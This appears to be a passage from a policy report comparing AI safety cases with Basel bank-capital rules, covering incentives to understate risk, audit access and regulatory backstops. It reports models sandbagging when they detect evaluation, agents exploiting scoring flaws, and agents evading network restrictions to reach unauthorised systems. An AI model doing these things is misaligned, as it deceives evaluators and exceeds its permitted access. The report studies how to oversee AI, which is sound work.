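*Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the Basel Committee's consensus on rules took many years and depended on earlier bank failures. It is unenthusiastic about an early attempt at similar international standards for AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It notes that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and became law only later, so AI companies could start now without waiting for legislation.

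None of these works compares safety cases with loan models point by point. The comparison below is this report's own, and it applies the banking evidence to AI.

### Who gains from a favourable result

In both industries, the people who assess the risk work for a company that wants a low estimate. A bank that reports a lower probability of default needs less capital, and a developer that reports a lower risk can release its system sooner. According to Lawfare, a developer that spends longer on safety releases its systems later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next system.

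A bank saves a little more capital each time it lowers its risk estimate, whereas a safety case usually supports a yes-or-no decision. A developer therefore gains nothing by improving a result that is already good enough, but may gain a great deal by moving one from just above the limit to just below it. The incentive to understate risk should be strongest near the limit. Banks' trading desks offer some evidence for this, as they seem to have strategically under-reported risk when they were near the number of exceptions at which penalties began.

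A mistake also has different consequences. A bank that understates its risk still has some capital to absorb losses. If a developer wrongly concludes that its system lacks a dangerous ability, it may release the system with no safeguard against that ability. Mandatory insurance would make somebody set money aside for damages, but no payment makes up for thousands of deaths, and an insurer can also fail.

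Nobody has tested whether developers' assessments respond to these incentives as banks' estimates did. The German study compared loans whose PD affected required capital with loans whose PD did not. A similar study of AI would need many assessments of the same abilities, some that determined whether a system was released and some that didn't. Developers have released too few frontier systems for that, and most of the assessments are confidential.

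### A formula and an argument

Under Basel II, the regulator wrote the formula and the bank supplied up to four numbers for each loan. In a safety case, the developer typically chooses the objective, the steps of the argument and the evidence for each step. The developer has about as much freedom as a bank would have had if regulators had let it calculate capital entirely with its own credit model, which the Basel Committee never allowed for loans.

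Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards: training the system to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on its answers and a team that investigates suspicious accounts. Each fails to stop 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. If a single trick, such as putting the request in code, defeats all three at once, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. The developer's assumption about independence can change the result by a factor of 10,000. The equivalent assumption in the Basel formula is the correlation R, which the Basel Committee set itself instead of leaving it to the banks.

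Touzet and colleagues discuss another weakness of long arguments. A developer has to be more confident in each claim than in the conclusion that depends on them all. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, it has to be 99.99% sure of each claim, and few claims about AI systems deserve that much confidence.

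Developers also replace claims they can't test with related claims they can. A developer can't test whether terrorists would succeed with its system's help, so it might test whether volunteers do better in a laboratory exercise. The substitution may be reasonable, but it adds an approximation that doesn't show up in the result. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose critique Touzet and colleagues summarise, warned in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is and unconsciously disregard the rest. She thought people writing safety cases should try to show that the system is unsafe.

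The developer can also change the definition of what counts as dangerous. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital Fairness AI Self-Regulation and the Limits of Voluntary Safety Framework* points out that when a company revises its own threshold for dangerous abilities, outsiders can't tell whether a system that no longer crosses it has become safer. A bank could lower its risk estimates, but it couldn't lower the 8% minimum capital requirement.

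A fixed formula would have its own problems. The Basel Committee could write one because lenders had seen borrowers default for centuries and broadly agreed on why it happens. Nobody understands AI catastrophes well enough to write a similar formula for them. One written in 2024 might have left out the risk of AI agents working together to break into other companies' computers. A developer writing a safety case can add a new danger as soon as somebody discovers it.

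### One system, 11 hours or 270

A single analytic choice can greatly change the result of an AI evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating by the model.

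A system cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The estimate is lower if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. Either choice is defensible, because a system that cheats hasn't done the task but might have been able to, and finding a way around the rules is itself a worrying ability.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, compared with about three times in the Basel Committee's harder trading test. If a safety case set a limit of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below it under one scoring method and far above it under the other.

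This example is limited evidence about developers, because METR is an outside evaluator with no product to release, and it disclosed the range. METR also didn't consider the estimates robust, and had said in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A time horizon is also a measure of ability, not a direct measure of harm. But a developer making the same choice in a safety case would have a reason to prefer 11.3 hours, and a reader who saw only that number couldn't know how much it depended on the scoring.

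### Counting failures

Loan defaults are rare, but they happen often enough for a supervisor to eventually check a bank's estimates against them. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million a year, cannot practically be checked this way. A system would have to run for about 30 million years without causing a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it met the objective. Nobody can observe the Basel formula's once-in-a-thousand-years loss either, but the formula starts from default rates that a bank can observe, while a safety case has to start from something other than past catastrophes.

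Developers usually start by testing what their systems can do. Touzet and colleagues object that these tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The harm depends on who uses the system, what they attack and how well others defend themselves. A bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default (PD) is fairly directly connected to its losses, because a borrower who defaults costs it money. The connection between a high score on a chemistry test and a chemical weapons attack is much less certain.

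AI systems are easier to check than loans in one respect, because a reviewer can simulate failures instead of waiting for real ones. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring misses 1% of attacks, but it really misses 2%. A reviewer could run 1,000 simulated attacks and reject the claim if the monitoring missed 16 or more. This test would wrongly reject an accurate claim less than 5% of the time and would catch the false one about 84% of the time. The supervisor in the earlier example needed five years of defaults to have a 54% chance of catching a similar error in a bank's PD. The reviewer could also finish in weeks and repeat the test whenever it had doubts, while a supervisor cannot repeat a recession to retest the same borrowers.

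That calculation assumes that simulated attacks resemble real ones, but real attackers look for whatever the testers missed. The system may also behave differently when it's being tested, a problem bank supervisors didn't have with mortgages. Mehta cites experiments in which advanced models deliberately performed badly when they recognised that they were being evaluated. Even if the developer ran the test honestly, a low score could therefore mean either that the system lacks an ability or that it concealed it.

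Incidents also provide some evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A regulator can count such incidents and compare them with what developers predicted. They are more common than catastrophes, just as missed payments are more common than defaults. But a developer might find few incidents either because its systems are safe or because it didn't look hard for them.

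### Who can check

Bank supervisors had many advantages over anyone reviewing an AI safety case today, including the power to demand a bank's records and refuse its model. They still approved models in which the ECB later found thousands of faults.

Outside reviewers of AI developers have less access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually let outsiders see confidential information only under individual contracts, and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. The first is the best current practice. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and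 neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies is improving. In September 2026 Anthropic promised them permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that at most companies an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They would give a supervisor the authority to stop a system, and would count that authority as real only after somebody had used or tested it. The 1996 trading rules suggest they are right, because the supervisor's power to reject a bank's model mattered much more than the small automatic penalties.

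Even complete access may not be enough to recognise a problem. OpenAI's engineers could examine the company's systems directly and saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but they didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside reviewer with a few weeks and a list of documents could easily have missed it.

### Common tests and re-inspection

The Basel Committee used test portfolios to compare banks' risk estimates for the same assets, so differences in the estimates reflected the banks' methods. Giving every developer's AI system the same test would measure something different, since two systems may get different scores because one is more dangerous.

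A closer counterpart would have several assessors evaluate the same AI system. A regulator could choose one publicly available model and ask five developers and three outside evaluators to each write a safety case for it. If their estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of 20, the regulator would know not to rely on any one of them, and could find out which of the assessors' choices caused the difference. As with banks, agreement wouldn't prove that the estimates were right, especially if everyone used the same published tests.

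A test used for all developers loses value once they can prepare for it. For this reason, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models from banks for years. An AI regulator could likewise keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, although secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the test.

Regulators could also borrow Basel II's use test, which required a bank to use its estimates in its own business. Developers advertise their systems' abilities but argue in safety documents that those systems can't do certain dangerous things. Both claims may be true, because writing good software and making a biological weapon require different knowledge. But if a company told customers that its system could carry out a research project without help and told its regulator that the system was a poor researcher, the regulator should ask for an explanation.

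Re-inspection, the counterpart of the ECB's review of banks' models, would mean sending teams into several companies to examine past safety cases under common rules. The main difficulty is how quickly AI systems change. If five inspectors needed three months for each case, as assumed earlier for the ECB's investigations, and the developer changed its system substantially every month, the inspectors' report would describe a system several versions old. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automatic monitoring of the systems themselves. Audit findings would lapse once their main assumptions no longer held. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If the building time kept falling and the checking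 time didn't, everyone could see that the checks were becoming less thorough or less relevant.

### A crude backstop and a floor

The leverage ratio works because a bank can't reduce its total assets by changing an estimate. An AI counterpart would have to use a measure that is equally hard to dispute, such as the computing power used in training or whether a system has access to the internet. For example, a regulator could require every system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to stay disconnected from outside networks until outsiders had tested it, regardless of the developer's safety case. The 2026 incidents support such a rule, although they also show that a developer may fail to keep its systems disconnected.

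A crude rule would have the same drawbacks as the leverage ratio. A developer that made its systems much safer would get no credit, and one that trained equally dangerous systems with less computing power would escape the rule. Banks responded to flat rules by choosing riskier assets of the same size, and developers could similarly put more effort into whatever the rule didn't cover.

Touzet and colleagues would go further for the worst dangers and require proof that they can't happen. The US Navy similarly requires submarine builders to produce verifiable evidence that the hull will remain watertight. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can provide this kind of proof for today's AI systems, because developers don't design them part by part and can't fully explain how they work. They call for research to make such proof possible.

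An output floor is harder to copy than a leverage ratio because it needs a second, standard calculation of the same risk. Mehta proposes a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

```
effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach
```

Autonomy is scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most independent systems in the industry, and reach relative to the most widely used. A developer would publish its own figure and one based on a regulator's table of scores. Mehta doesn't say how far apart the two could be, but a floor like Basel's 72.5% would limit the gap. Suppose the developer gives its system 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach, so 6% of its training compute counts, while the regulator's table gives 0.6 and 0.5, so 30% counts. With the floor, the developer would have to count at least 72.5% of that 30%, or 21.75%, and its favourable scores would lower the figure much less.

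Compute-at-risk is simple to calculate, but there is no evidence that a system with twice as much of it would do twice as much harm. A bank's risk-weighted assets are at least supposed to predict losses in money, and a regulator can compare the fixed weights with actual losses. Mehta also scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, so a system's scores would stay the same if every company made its systems twice as autonomous.

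Mehta's measure of testing has similar problems. It adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a system misbehave and gives more weight to independent testers with deeper access. With his provisional weights, 1,000 hours of independent testing through an ordinary connection count the same as 200 hours with full access to the model. A developer could raise its total cheaply by paying for more hours of the same shallow tests. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work to prevent this, but somebody would then have to judge which work was repetitive.

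AI has no agreed standard measure on which a regulator could base a floor. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies differ substantially and that only a few, such as those of xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that common tests alone could provide such a measure. Engineers understand what determines the outcome of a car crash, so they can infer that a car that survives one at 100 km/h will survive one at a lower speed. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, so a system that passes a test may still behave dangerously in ordinary use.

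Regulators could set minimum precautions without a standard measure of risk. For instance, a developer might have to protect a frontier system against theft and investigate reports of misuse, no matter how low it estimated the risk to be. This would resemble Basel III's minimum values for probability of default and loss given default more than its output floor, since it would rule out only the most extreme conclusions.

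Mehta anticipates the objection that his ratios and buffers would seem rigorous but lack the conditions that make such measures work in banking. He answers that regulators should test the measures in pilot exercises and revise or drop those that fail. That is a good reason to collect the numbers, but it does not yet justify making a release depend on them.

### The case for starting with imperfect safety cases

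Supporters of safety cases accept many of these criticisms but still want developers to start writing safety cases. Buhl and colleagues argue that putting a safety argument in writing helps both the company and outsiders find the argument's weak points. A developer that has to explain why a test score implies safety may discover that it can't. Buhl and colleagues also want companies to share their early attempts and governments to build the capacity to review them.

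Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a similar case for regulation in general. They assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators know less than developers do. Even so, they think regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules for a technology that changes quickly. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, urgently building regulators' expertise, and probably moving towards specific rules later. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards* draws a similar lesson from Basel: standards don't have to be perfect if the people who write them keep improving them.

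Basel II made German banks record a probability of default (PD) for each loan before anybody knew which borrowers would default, so researchers could later show that the PDs were too low. Without that record, the banks could have said afterwards that they had always known the loans were risky. Safety cases could be checked in the same way if developers made predictions that could turn out wrong, such as how many attempts at misuse their safeguards would miss in the next six months. Reviewers would learn very little from a general assurance that the risk is acceptable.

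Bank supervisors also became more skilled, but in Europe this took about a decade. AI regulators may not have that long, and their early mistakes could do irreversible harm. Schuett and colleagues' plan therefore depends heavily on regulators hiring experts quickly, even though the companies they oversee want the same people.

A method becomes harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. By the time regulators wanted to restrict the loan models, large banks had spent years building them and had arranged their lending around the results. AI regulators could reduce this risk by accepting each safety case only for a fixed period, after which the developer would have to reapply and meet the current standard.
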